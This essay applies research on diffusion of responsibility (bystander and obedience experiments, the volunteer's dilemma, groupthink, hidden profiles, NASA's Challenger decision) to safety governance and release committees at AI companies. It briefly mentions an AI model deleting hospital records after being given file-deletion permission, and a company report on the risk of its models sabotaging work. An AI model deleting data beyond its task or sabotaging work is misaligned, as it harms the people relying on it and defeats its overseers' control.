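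Thompson suggests describing the failure more narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused an entire oil spill, but particular people skipped the usual precautions at the well. He also argues that a manager can be responsible without having foreseen exactly which subordinate would skip which step, because some kinds of fault are so common in organizations that any competent manager should guard against them. In the hospital example, nobody could have been expected to predict the deleted records, but someone could have asked what the model might do with permission to delete files.

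This approach accounts for only part of the responsibility. Thompson concedes that after investigators have blamed everyone as much as is fair, the harm may still be far greater than the individual faults combined. He therefore turns from blame for the past to duties for the future.

### Naming one accountable owner

Thompson proposes making specific people responsible for overseeing the organization's structure and changing it when necessary. If they neglect this duty, it will be clear whom to blame, even when many hands contributed to the failure itself. He notes the irony that this requires "more hands," although with better-defined duties.

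Companies often name several bodies rather than a single owner. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind policy under which the bodies approving a response plan might include its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. An outsider could not tell from this whose refusal would be final. A single owner for each release, test and training run would settle the question, and OpenAI's promise to clarify who can stop a test is a step in that direction.

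The owner can easily become a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a position that absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An essay on AIhub adds that people in such positions quietly correct the system's errors, and the system gets the credit for being reliable. NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* warns that the search for one guilty person can hide faults in the wider system. Thompson sees a similar danger when a leader publicly "takes responsibility," suffers few consequences and ends the search for other causes.

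The commission on the September 11 attacks deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and Thompson argues that this weakened its proposals. For example, it reported that information had not been shared but did not identify who had failed to share it, so reformers could not tell which jobs to redesign. An inquiry can establish who did what without aiming to punish them.

Whether the owner of a release can prevent a failure or only take the blame for it depends largely on what the job includes. The owner needs the authority to stop the release, enough time to examine it and direct access to the people who did the work. Barkett and colleagues would also prevent managers who are under pressure to ship from overriding a decision to halt.

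Even a powerful owner may share the organization's mistaken beliefs. Lawrence Mulloy was clearly responsible for *Challenger*'s boosters and for deciding whether to waive the launch constraint, but he kept waiving it because he believed the damage was acceptable.

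## What bystander and obedience experiments show

Lawrence Mulloy knew that the decision about the booster seals was his, but in many emergencies several people notice the same danger and nobody is in charge. Social psychologists began studying such situations after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The New York Times reported that 38 witnesses had watched the attack, which lasted more than half an hour, without calling the police. Psychologists have since questioned that account, but the experiments it inspired don't depend on it.

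### The seizure and the smoke

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) staged an epileptic seizure. Each participant, a student at New York University, sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. Only one microphone worked at a time, and every other voice the student heard was a recording. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and fell silent. To help him, the student only had to leave the room and tell an assistant at the end of the corridor.

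| Who the student thought could hear | Students | Reported before the voice cut off | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student alone | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| The student and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| The student and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who felt solely responsible eventually reported the seizure, but 38 percent of those who believed four others were listening never did. No one who had waited three minutes reported it after that. The students who never reported it were still concerned, and many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help.

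Students in the larger groups said they had known that others were listening, but that this hadn't affected what they did. If people can't detect the effect in themselves, a company is unlikely to find it by asking employees whether they feel responsible for safety.

The victim's chance of getting help fell less than the individual figures suggest. If five bystanders each have a 31 percent chance of reporting before the voice cuts off, and they act independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent, compared with 85 percent for a lone bystander. But the group was slower to help. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds the victim had about an even chance of help from a single bystander and no chance from a group of five.

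In another experiment of the same period, Latané and Darley let smoke into a waiting room while participants filled in questionnaires. According to Macmillan's psychology textbook, 75 percent of those who were alone reported the smoke. Only 10 percent did so when they sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and returned to their forms.

Shared responsibility can't be the whole explanation, because people in the waiting room could watch each other. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* describes Latané and Darley's account, in which a bystander helps only after noticing the event, interpreting it as an emergency and accepting responsibility for acting. Other people's presence can interfere in three ways.

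Shared responsibility affects people who already believe there is an emergency. The seizure study comes close to isolating this effect, because no student could see or hear how the others were reacting.

Other people's calm affects whether a bystander believes there is danger. Someone who is unsure about the smoke sees her neighbors keeping straight faces while they make up their own minds, and concludes that it must be harmless. Because she sincerely believes this, her case is closer to normalization of deviance than to diffusion of responsibility, although it develops in two minutes rather than several years.

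A bystander may also fear looking foolish. He believes there may be a fire but doesn't want to run out of the room over what turns out to be a faulty radiator. Students in the seizure study had this worry too, although they were alone in their rooms.

Each of these needs its own remedy. Naming one person to act addresses shared responsibility but does not help a group whose members have reassured one another. Members of such a group would have to write down what they think before they see anyone else's reaction. A confidential channel would help people who fear embarrassment.

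### The volunteer's dilemma

People can also leave a job undone when they fully understand the danger and don't care what anyone thinks of them. Andreas Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) describes a game in which this happens.

Suppose *N* people each gain a benefit *b* only if at least one of them acts. Anyone who acts loses *c*, which is less than *b*, and so gets *b* − *c* overall. Let each person wait with probability *q*. Anyone who waits gets *b* unless the other *N* − 1 people all wait too, so the expected gain from waiting is *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)). In the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone follows the same strategy and nobody can do better by changing, the two amounts are equal, so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)). The chance that all *N* people wait is *q*^*N*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

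If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, a person on her own would always act. In a group, the figures are as follows.

| People who could act | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 40 | 4% | 19% |

The forty people in the warehouse would therefore leave the fire door open almost one time in five, even though each of them wants it shut and would have shut it if alone.

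As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts levels off at *c*/*b*, the ratio of the cost of acting to the benefit, which here is 20 percent. Beyond about ten people, adding more makes little difference, but lowering the cost still does. If the cost fell to a twentieth of the benefit, the chance that all ten would wait would drop from 17 percent to about 4. On this model, a company with a long list of people who receive safety alerts would gain more by making it easy to respond than by shortening the list.

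The model assumes that everyone has the same costs and benefits and knows it, that they all decide at once without communicating, that they care only about their own payoffs, and that one person's action is enough. It also assumes that each person acts at random with the same probability, which is the easiest assumption to change. The game has *N* other equilibria, and in each one a particular person acts while everyone else waits. The job then always gets done, and nobody has a reason to behave differently. The group only needs a way to settle who that person is, such as a duty roster.

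People sometimes settle who will act without a roster. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, had 328 students in Mannheim play for money, with costs that varied between players. When costs differ, the randomizing equilibrium absurdly implies that if only one of three bystanders at a lake can swim, the two who can't are each more likely to jump in than the one who can.

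The students behaved more sensibly. When one player would lose 10 points by acting and the other would lose 50, out of a possible 100, only 5 percent of the players with less to lose waited, compared with 81 percent of those with more to lose. Players apparently expected whoever would lose less to act. A smaller advantage had less effect in a larger group. Players who would lose 40 points when everyone else would lose 50 waited 33 percent of the time with one partner and 70 percent of the time with four.

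The students were also more willing to act than the theory predicts. With equal costs of 50 points, 39 percent of students in pairs and 72 percent of those in groups of five waited, compared with the predicted 50 and 84 percent.

Later results are stronger evidence against the prediction that bigger groups fail more often. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, confirmed that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but found that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer. *Application*, an online textbook chapter that refits their model to the same data, estimates that people volunteered 67 percent of the time in pairs and 20 percent in groups of twelve. At those rates, nobody would volunteer in about 11 percent of pairs and 7 percent of groups of twelve. In the equilibrium for the same payoffs, the chance that nobody volunteers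 rises from about 6 percent in pairs to 22 percent in groups of twelve.

Goeree and his co-authors explain the difference by assuming that people's choices are partly random. In a large group, somebody is likely to act even when doing so is slightly against her interest. The 17 percent figure for ten people is therefore a poor forecast for a real team, although the idea that each person has less incentive to act in a larger group is well supported.

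### Why someone usually helps

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined experiments from the 1960s to 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If half of lone bystanders helped, roughly 36 percent of those with others present would. This effect is much smaller than the drop from 85 to 31 percent in the seizure study.

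The bystander effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when the bystanders were not strangers. It was also weaker when the other bystanders were real participants instead of actors told to do nothing. Fischer and his colleagues suggest that people recognize a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, which makes them more agitated and more likely to help.

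In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and just under four intervened. Each extra bystander raised the odds that someone would help by about 10 percent.

These results are compatible with the experiments. Roughly three-quarters of the people present did nothing, yet the victim nearly always got help. Philpot and colleagues point out that they did not test whether each person would have been more likely to step in alone. They also defined intervening broadly, counting even a calming gesture. They treated everyone except the two main opponents as a bystander, so some of the helpers may have been friends.

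A street fight is also a favorable case because one person who pulls an aggressor away may end it. In an organization, managers can overrule an engineer who objects to a launch, as they did with several engineers at Thiokol. It therefore also matters what people do after someone in authority tells them to continue.

### Milgram's experiments

Stanley Milgram studied obedience at Yale in the early 1960s. He told each participant, the "teacher," to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test. The shocks were not real, and the learner was an actor whose complaints came from a tape recorder. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. In the best-known version, described in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, 65 percent of participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

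That figure comes from one of many versions. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 percent went to the maximum shock, while the rest refused at some point. Several factors affected obedience, including the experimenter's distance from the teacher, the teacher's closeness to the learner, how indirectly the teacher caused the harm, and whether other people pressed the teacher to disobey.

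In the version of Milgram's obedience experiment most like work at a large company, the participant did a subsidiary part of the task while someone else gave the shocks. Of 40 participants, 37 continued to the end, compared with 26 of 40 in the best-known version. In another version, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, and only four of 40 participants reached the maximum shock. Participants evidently found it easy to keep making a small, necessary contribution, but most stopped when colleagues openly refused to continue.

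Ethical rules now prevent researchers from repeating the full procedure. Jerry Burger published a partial replication in 2009 that stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. At that point, 70 percent of participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's comparable version. If they had gone on to 450 volts at the same rate as Milgram's participants, about 55 percent of all participants would have reached it. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 participants went as far as 150 volts.

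Replications at lower voltages don't resolve doubts about Milgram's original data. Gina Perry, who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*, went through his recordings and papers. She found that the experimenter often departed from his script to press reluctant participants harder, and that many participants had doubted that the shocks were real. Someone who suspects a trick and carries on may just be polite or curious, so the 65 percent figure is an unreliable measure of how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger. The differences between versions of the experiment are more useful, though they would also be misleading if participants found some versions more believable than others.

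### Obedience or belief in the cause?

Milgram eventually concluded that people under authority enter an "agentic state," in which they see themselves as carrying out another person's wishes and stop feeling responsible for the result. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher disagree in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012). They argue that people do terrible things when they identify with an authority who presents those acts as virtuous, and that Milgram's participants continued because they believed they were helping science.

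The evidence for this account is suggestive but thin. *Shock Treatment* describes a test in which modern observers read about the different versions of Milgram's experiment and estimated how far each would lead a participant to identify with the experimenter. Participants had obeyed more in the versions that received higher estimates. But Milgram never measured identification, and the observers were judging it decades later.

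In *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), Birney, Reicher and colleagues ran experiments using an online task modeled on Milgram's. They told some participants that the study would advance neuroscience and others social science, expecting neuroscience to seem more like real science. In two studies the neuroscience group followed harmful instructions for longer, but a third study did not reproduce the result.

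An employer would need to know which account is right. If people obey because they have stopped feeling responsible, reminding them that they are responsible should help. People who obey because they believe in the cause may already feel very responsible for the project's success, and they would have to be convinced that the next step harms the project.

### What carries over to AI developers

Nobody has published a bystander or obedience experiment on the staff of an AI laboratory. Nor has anyone published a count of how many people at such a company noticed a particular danger and how many of them reported it. The interviews by Widder and Nafus come closest, but they concern people whose employers had already divided up the work. Applying a percentage from the bystander or obedience experiments to Anthropic or OpenAI would be a guess.

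Trouble with an AI model is seldom as obvious as a man choking. An odd line in a training log is more like the smoke from the vent, because someone has to decide what it means. AI staff are experts and should recognize trouble faster than students, but experts can disagree about what such a line means. Fischer and colleagues found the bystander effect weaker in obvious danger, so it is probably strongest when a warning looks trivial at first.

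People can also leave a problem to someone with more expertise. In Diekmann's experiment, most players who stood to lose more by acting left it to a partner who stood to lose much less. In one version of the seizure study, Darley and Latané told students that the other listener had worked in an emergency ward. All five students in that version still reported the seizure promptly, but five is too few to support a conclusion. A team with one recognized specialist may do well if she has seen the warning, but if she hasn't, her colleagues may all be waiting for her to act.

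An engineer can ask her coworkers whether anyone has reported a problem, and she can check again later. The students in the seizure study could not find out what anyone else was doing, and the volunteer's dilemma assumes the same. Being able to ask is a good reason to expect less diffusion of responsibility among coworkers, and Fischer et al.'s finding about bystanders who were not strangers supports this. However, the fear of embarrassment may be worse among coworkers than among strangers, since coworkers may remember a false alarm when the next promotion is decided.

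Having more time than Milgram's participants is not always an advantage for an AI employee. The participants had less than an hour and nobody to consult, while an employee can think a decision over for weeks. But the voltage in Milgram's experiment rose 15 volts at a time, so each shock was barely worse than the one before, and a participant who stopped at 300 volts had to explain to himself why he had given 285. Months of small steps toward a release could put an employee in the same position.

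The experiments apply most directly to OpenAI's security alerts, which go to three teams at once. The instruction to pause when in doubt makes it easier to act, since nobody has to defend the decision afterwards. Naming one person on each shift to decide, with the other teams as backup, would take almost no effort, and nobody would have to guess who is dealing with an alert.

Employees of AI companies can resign, but Milgram's participants were also free to leave, and they could keep their payment. Resigning from an AI company means giving up far more. It also isn't the act that the volunteer's dilemma calls for, because the model is still there the next day and the team has lost the member most willing to object. Others may follow if she refuses publicly, as Milgram's participants did when their fellow teachers stopped, but if she leaves quietly, her colleagues may learn only that she wanted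 a change.

Haslam and Reicher's account may fit AI companies better than Milgram's own. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge on the grounds that rivals would carry on anyway. An employee who accepts that reason can work on a model that worries her without feeling that she is obeying anyone. She may be right, but an outsider watching her work could not tell whether she had judged the risk well or had been swayed by loyalty to the company.

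## How committees come to accept risk

Members of a release committee can talk a decision over with one another, unlike most participants in the bystander and obedience experiments. Companies hold committee meetings partly because they expect discussion to correct individual mistakes. It often does, but people with mild doubts can also talk one another into a decision that none of them would have made alone.

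### Stoner's questionnaire

In *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (1961), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, James Stoner compared the risks people accept alone with those they accept in a group. He used a questionnaire of twelve short stories by the psychologists Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan. In one, an engineer can keep a secure job with a modest salary or join a new company that may fail but would pay far more if it succeeded. Respondents choose the lowest odds of success at which the engineer should move, from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10, or advise against moving at all.

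Stoner's management students answered alone and then discussed each story in small groups until they agreed. The groups generally accepted lower odds of success than their members had on average, and psychologists named this the "risky shift." Teaching notes from the University of Sussex give diffusion of responsibility as an early explanation, meaning that no single member would have to take the blame if a joint decision turned out badly.

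That explanation doesn't predict the shifts toward caution that researchers also found. In one of the twelve stories, a couple who have been quarreling must decide whether to marry, and groups tended to want better odds than their members had wanted individually. If sharing responsibility simply made people bolder, it should have done so for the couple as well as the engineer. According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization*, replications supported Stoner's basic finding, but later work overturned the idea that groups always become riskier. Discussion tends to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned, which is called group polarization.

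Responsibility may still have some effect. In *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University, David Runyan asked groups to agree on a gamble involving someone outside the group. Groups whose decision was only advisory chose significantly riskier gambles than those whose decision was binding, and groups of friends chose riskier ones than groups of strangers. This is one student's experiment, but a release committee also decides about risks to people outside the committee.

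### Why discussion strengthens opinions

Macmillan's *Group Decision Making* describes two explanations of polarization that have lasted. One is that members hear new arguments. If most members lean toward release, most of their arguments will favor it, and each member will hear some for the first time. The other is social comparison. People like to hold the view their group admires at least as strongly as their colleagues do, so a member who finds that she is only average may adopt a stronger version of it. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review concluded that both processes contribute and that arguments tended to have the larger effect.

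Suppose a company releases a model only if its five-person committee is at least 80 percent confident that the safeguards are adequate. Each member starts out 50 percent confident and then sees one piece of evidence that favors adequacy by 3 to 2. All five are now 60 percent confident, so they lean toward release, but none is confident enough to approve it.

If the five pieces of evidence are independent, the committee can multiply the odds. (3/2)⁵ is about 7.6 to 1, or 88 percent, so the members are right to be more confident after the meeting than before it. But if all five members read the same evaluation report, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and their confidence should stay at 60 percent. They may become overconfident because hearing the same evidence from five people feels like hearing five reasons.

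Committee members can change their views without any evidence, by comparing themselves with one another. If people at the company admire confidence, and each member wants to be 5 percentage points more confident than the last average she heard, the committee's average confidence rises from 60 to 80 percent in four rounds of discussion.

People can also persuade themselves. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. Repeating their own view made people's attitudes more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. A manager who presents the case for release at four meetings may therefore be more convinced after the last than she was at the first, even if nobody has told her anything new.

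A divided committee behaves differently. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports that in two experiments with 455 undergraduates, opposing camps placed in the same group moved toward each other, and this shift was much larger than the usual polarization. Whoever appoints a committee can therefore influence its decision just by choosing people who lean the same way. Adding committed skeptics would counteract this, although the resulting compromise would not necessarily be right.

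### Groupthink and *Challenger*

The best-known theory of bad committee decisions is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis proposed in the early 1970s after studying failures such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. In groupthink, members want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out the full theory as a causal chain:

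- **Conditions:** The group must be cohesive. Groupthink becomes likelier if the group is also cut off from outsiders, has a leader who pushes a preferred option, lacks methodical procedures, or consists of similar people. Stress and recent failures add to the risk.
- **Symptoms:** Members feel invulnerable, assume their cause is moral, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They also censor themselves, press dissenters to conform and believe that everyone agrees. Some become "mindguards," who keep unwelcome information from the group.
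- **Defects:** The group considers too few alternatives and objectives, searches poorly for information and favors what supports its choice. It does not reconsider the risks of that choice or the merits of options it has rejected, and it makes no contingency plans.

Several researchers applied groupthink theory to the *Challenger* launch. James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded 88 statements in the presidential commission's report as evidence for or against groupthink. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that twice as many statements supported groupthink as contradicted it, and that the ratio rose in the last 24 hours before launch.

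Aldag and Fuller were unconvinced. The coders had found no statements about the group's cohesion, which Janis considered essential. Agreement may also rise just before a decision because groups ordinarily converge on an answer. Without a comparison group of good decisions, nobody could tell whether a successful launch would have produced a similar score.

Two other analyses of the commission's report show how much the findings depend on the analyst. Moorhead, Ference and Neck found all eight symptoms of groupthink, while Esser's own analysis found five. The three it did not find were the illusion of invulnerability, belief in the group's morality and the stereotyping of outsiders.

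Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster* says groupthink was the dominant account of the launch until Diane Vaughan published her book in 1996. Her evidence fits groupthink poorly. Janis had described a close-knit group whose members suppress their disagreements, but Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, counts 34 participants in the teleconference, at three locations, and calls the discussion "heated and adversarial." Several engineers at Thiokol had stated their objections at length.

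Vaughan's larger reason is that the causes of the decision lay outside the meeting. By her account, everyone in the meeting, including the objectors, followed beliefs and rules that NASA had built up over years of accepting damaged O-rings. A theory about pressure within a group can't explain why people in three places already shared the same idea of acceptable risk. If she is right, a friendlier chair or a longer discussion would not have been enough, because the participants would still have judged the danger of the cold by the same standards.

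Vaughan also found a bias in the commission's evidence. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference. Some favored the launch, but the commission called as witnesses only the seven who opposed it. Researchers who looked for groupthink in the commission's report therefore relied on a record that made managers and engineers look more clearly divided than they were.

The evidence for groupthink is stronger in the private caucus at Thiokol, where the group was much smaller. Telling Bob Lund to put on his management hat looks like pressure on a dissenter, and the silence when the teleconference resumed looks like self-censorship. But the pressure came from Lund's superior, so ordinary deference to a boss would also explain why he changed his position.

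### What survived of groupthink in the laboratory

The experimental support for groupthink is weak, and it is weakest for the central claim of Janis's theory, that cohesive groups are more prone to groupthink. Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found little evidence for this claim. In three of them, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A separate analysis of nine studies found no overall relationship between a group's cohesion and the quality of its decisions.

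The results for leadership were more consistent. In four studies, groups whose leader was directive or had a strong need for power brought up fewer facts, considered fewer solutions, or both. In one of these studies, groups tended to accept the solution their leader proposed early on, but members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups agreed with their own group's solution. A chief executive who opens a meeting by saying he hopes to release on Thursday may therefore get a unanimous recommendation from people who are not persuaded.

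Aldag and Fuller pointed out that even this finding is partly true by definition, since a leader who discourages alternatives will hear fewer of them. The experiments also relied on students making hypothetical or simulated decisions. Aldag and Fuller concluded that no study had tested the full theory and that none had produced results entirely consistent with it. Esser, who had much the same evidence, thought it was too early to judge. In a later article, Aldag repeated his and Fuller's verdict that groupthink had thrived despite "a quarter century virtually devoid of support."

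### When only one member knows

A committee can make a bad decision even if its leader is impartial and everyone speaks freely. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 by asking groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student body president. One candidate was clearly the best on the full evidence. When every member had all the information, more than four-fifths of the groups chose him. In other groups, the researchers told every member about his weaknesses but divided the information about his strengths among them. The members of each group still had all the information between them, but fewer than a fifth of these groups chose him. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile.

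The five members of the release committee might all know the same three reasons to release a model, while each also knows one reason against it that nobody else knows. Each member would then see three reasons for release and one against, so all five would favor it, even though together they know five reasons against it.

Discussion probably won't bring this out. Suppose each member has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any given reason she knows. A reason that all five know then has a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of coming up, while a reason that only one knows has a 40 percent chance. On average, the committee hears about 2.8 reasons for release and 2 against, so it still favors release. Nobody has hidden anything, and each member may sincerely think that the reasons for release outweigh her one doubt.

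In a 2012 meta-analysis, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the information that every member had than of the information that only one member had. Those that mentioned more of this unshared information made better decisions. Hidden-profile groups were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

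The problem is usually less clear-cut at work than in these experiments. The researchers choose shared facts that mislead, and members often don't know who has special knowledge, whereas everyone at an AI company knows that the head of security has seen things the others have not. But the students had all the facts between them, while a real committee may never receive some of them.

### What AI developers disclose about their committees

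OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leadership, is the clearest example of a release committee at an AI developer. Research on polarization suggests looking first at whether its members already lean toward caution or risk when leadership appoints them. Leadership could choose people who disagree, but OpenAI's published rules don't show whether it does.

If Runyan's result holds outside the laboratory, the group's advisory role may also lead members to recommend a little more risk than they would accept if the decision were theirs. The chief executive, meanwhile, may treat their recommendation as proof that the experts are satisfied. Each would then be relying on the other to be careful. OpenAI's board has a more powerful committee, the Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee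 could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

Anthropic barely had a committee under its 2025 policy, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together. Two people can reassure each other, but most of the experiments used larger groups, so they provide little evidence about pairs. At Google DeepMind, several councils may share the work. In April 2025 the company named the executives who led two of them, including its cofounder Shane Legg, who led the AGI Safety Council.

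Outsiders know least about dissent. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for safety cases in training would have staff write down their disagreements. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, along with reviews by METR and by an internal team whose job was to stress-test the company's alignment work. Readers can compare the company's reasoning with its reviewers' criticisms, but they can't learn from these documents what happened in the meetings where executives decided to release a model.

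None of the three companies routinely publishes the votes or minutes of its safety committees. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often members disagree, whether the most senior person speaks first, or how often executives reject a recommendation to wait. Even a published record of unanimous approvals would be hard to interpret, because members could all agree either because the models were good or because the committee was compliant.

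### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Writing down judgments before a discussion takes little effort and records each member's opinion before she hears anyone else's. But circulating those opinions at the start could make the committee's decision worse. In experiments published in 2010, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed. They also solved fewer hidden profiles, which are problems that can be solved only by combining information held by different members. A committee would do better to collect the votes privately and circulate the evidence, with each member listing anything she knows that the others may not.

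Many organizations appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan. Several experiments found this better than having no opposition, but real disagreement works better still. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who faced a sincere dissenter thought of more original solutions than those who faced a devil's advocate. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported in 2006 that groups whose members initially disagreed solved more hidden profiles, problems in which members must pool what each of them knows to find the best answer. This was true even when every member had started with a wrong answer. A dissenter can be useful even when mistaken, because disagreement seems to make people look harder at the evidence.

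A company can't order anyone to disagree sincerely, but it can put a known skeptic on the committee and, when her term ends, avoid replacing her for slowing things down. A devil's advocate is also easier to ignore than a sincere skeptic, since colleagues know that a devil's advocate would have objected to any plan.

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularized, members imagine that the project has already failed and write down why. This gives doubters a respectable reason to speak. In an experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), participants who reviewed a university's plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it after a premortem than after other kinds of critique. Less confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the experiment did not show that premortems lead to better decisions. A release committee would benefit most from a premortem if members had to name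 a test that could reveal each imagined failure and then check whether anyone had run it.

Some evidence also supports making members answer for the decision. Esser describes an experiment in which students played prison administrators after a riot. Groups whose members expected to account for their decisions found it harder to agree and chose less risky options than groups whose members did not. The researchers thought that accountability would help a group that feared failure but not one carried away by the prospect of a great success. An AI company about to release its most capable model may well resemble the second kind of group.

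## How organizational structure hides risk information

The officials who approved *Challenger*'s launch lacked several of the most important facts. In *System Effects*, Vaughan attributes this largely to structural secrecy, meaning that senior officials depended on information from the groups below them, and the way NASA divided its work obscured how serious the problem was. She contrasts this with individual secrecy, in which particular people keep bad news from their superiors.

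### What NASA's senior managers did not know

Specialization was one cause of hidden risk information in the space shuttle program. In 1985, engineers from Thiokol and Marshall ran small-scale pressure tests on the booster joint in Utah, and some of them grew worried and frustrated. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that this group did not report to the shuttle program office at Johnson Space Center. Nobody had to conceal the tests from Arnold Aldrich, who ran that office, because the booster project handled them and he was responsible for the whole shuttle.

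Doubts also dropped out of reports on their way up. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which had built the orbiter, feared that ice on the pad might cause damage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, the Rockwell executive Bob Glaysher told NASA that his company "cannot assure that it is safe to fly." Aldrich took this as a concern but not as a request to stop. Jesse Moore, the shuttle director at headquarters, said he didn't hear about Rockwell's or Thiokol's worries until after the accident. NASA had four levels of review, so a doubt had to be passed up three times to reach the top. If each manager passes on a given doubt 80 percent of the time, it reaches the top about half the time.

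Senior managers also relied on reporting by exception, in which people report a matter upward only if it breaks a rule or remains unresolved. This saves executives from reading everything, but a problem no longer has to be reported once someone lower down has accepted it. When Moore and Aldrich reviewed *Challenger*'s readiness, neither knew about the launch constraint on the booster seals, the reason for it or the six waivers.

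Under this system, managers take silence to mean that there is no problem. On the afternoon before the launch, the mission management team asked its members to call if any problem arose. That evening Thiokol's engineers argued against launching. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, had recommended telling Aldrich about Thiokol's concerns, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided against it. Aldrich therefore heard nothing, just as he would have if nobody had found a problem.

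Even people who saw the damage had trouble recognizing what it meant. Vaughan describes three kinds of misleading signal:

- **Mixed signals** came when flights with less damage followed a bad one. After the erosion on the second flight in 1981, no field joint on a recovered booster eroded again for more than two years.
- **Weak signals** seemed too unusual to recur. The severe nozzle damage on 51-B fits this description, because managers blamed it on a leak test that they had since changed.
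- **Routine signals** came so often that people took them as proof the shuttle was behaving as expected. By late 1985, reviewers were treating erosion this way.

### Telling structural secrecy from concealment

Lawrence Mulloy testified that everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings. The commission found this disturbing because the readiness review for *Challenger* had not mentioned the O-rings. Vaughan partly agrees with Mulloy. In her account, people throughout the agency knew about the erosion and its history but did not think it threatened the flight. The two findings are compatible. Headquarters had approved flights with "some" erosion in 1984, but Moore did not know that Marshall had since considered the problem serious enough to warrant a launch constraint.

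One way to tell the two kinds of secrecy apart is to ask whether the information would have reached the decision-maker if everyone had followed the reporting rules honestly. If not, the rules need changing, and punishing people for concealment will achieve little. Reinartz is a borderline case because he knew about the dispute and chose not to pass it on, but testified that he thought the engineers had dealt with it satisfactorily.

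Prosecutors tend to look for concealment. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how strictly it controlled its tests. The state's claims are still allegations, and OpenAI responds in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that it has been transparent and has published detailed technical and independent reports.

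### Compartments inside AI companies

AI developers restrict what their own staff can see, partly to prevent theft and partly to protect commercial secrets. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting," under which only people admitted to a project could discuss it. Staff working on the o1 model had to check that a colleague had been admitted to the project before mentioning it in a shared office. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind researchers had to wait six months before publishing papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic.

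These restrictions have a good purpose, since a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a detailed test report on how a model helps to make a pathogen could be dangerous. But each restriction also leaves fewer people able to connect one warning with another.

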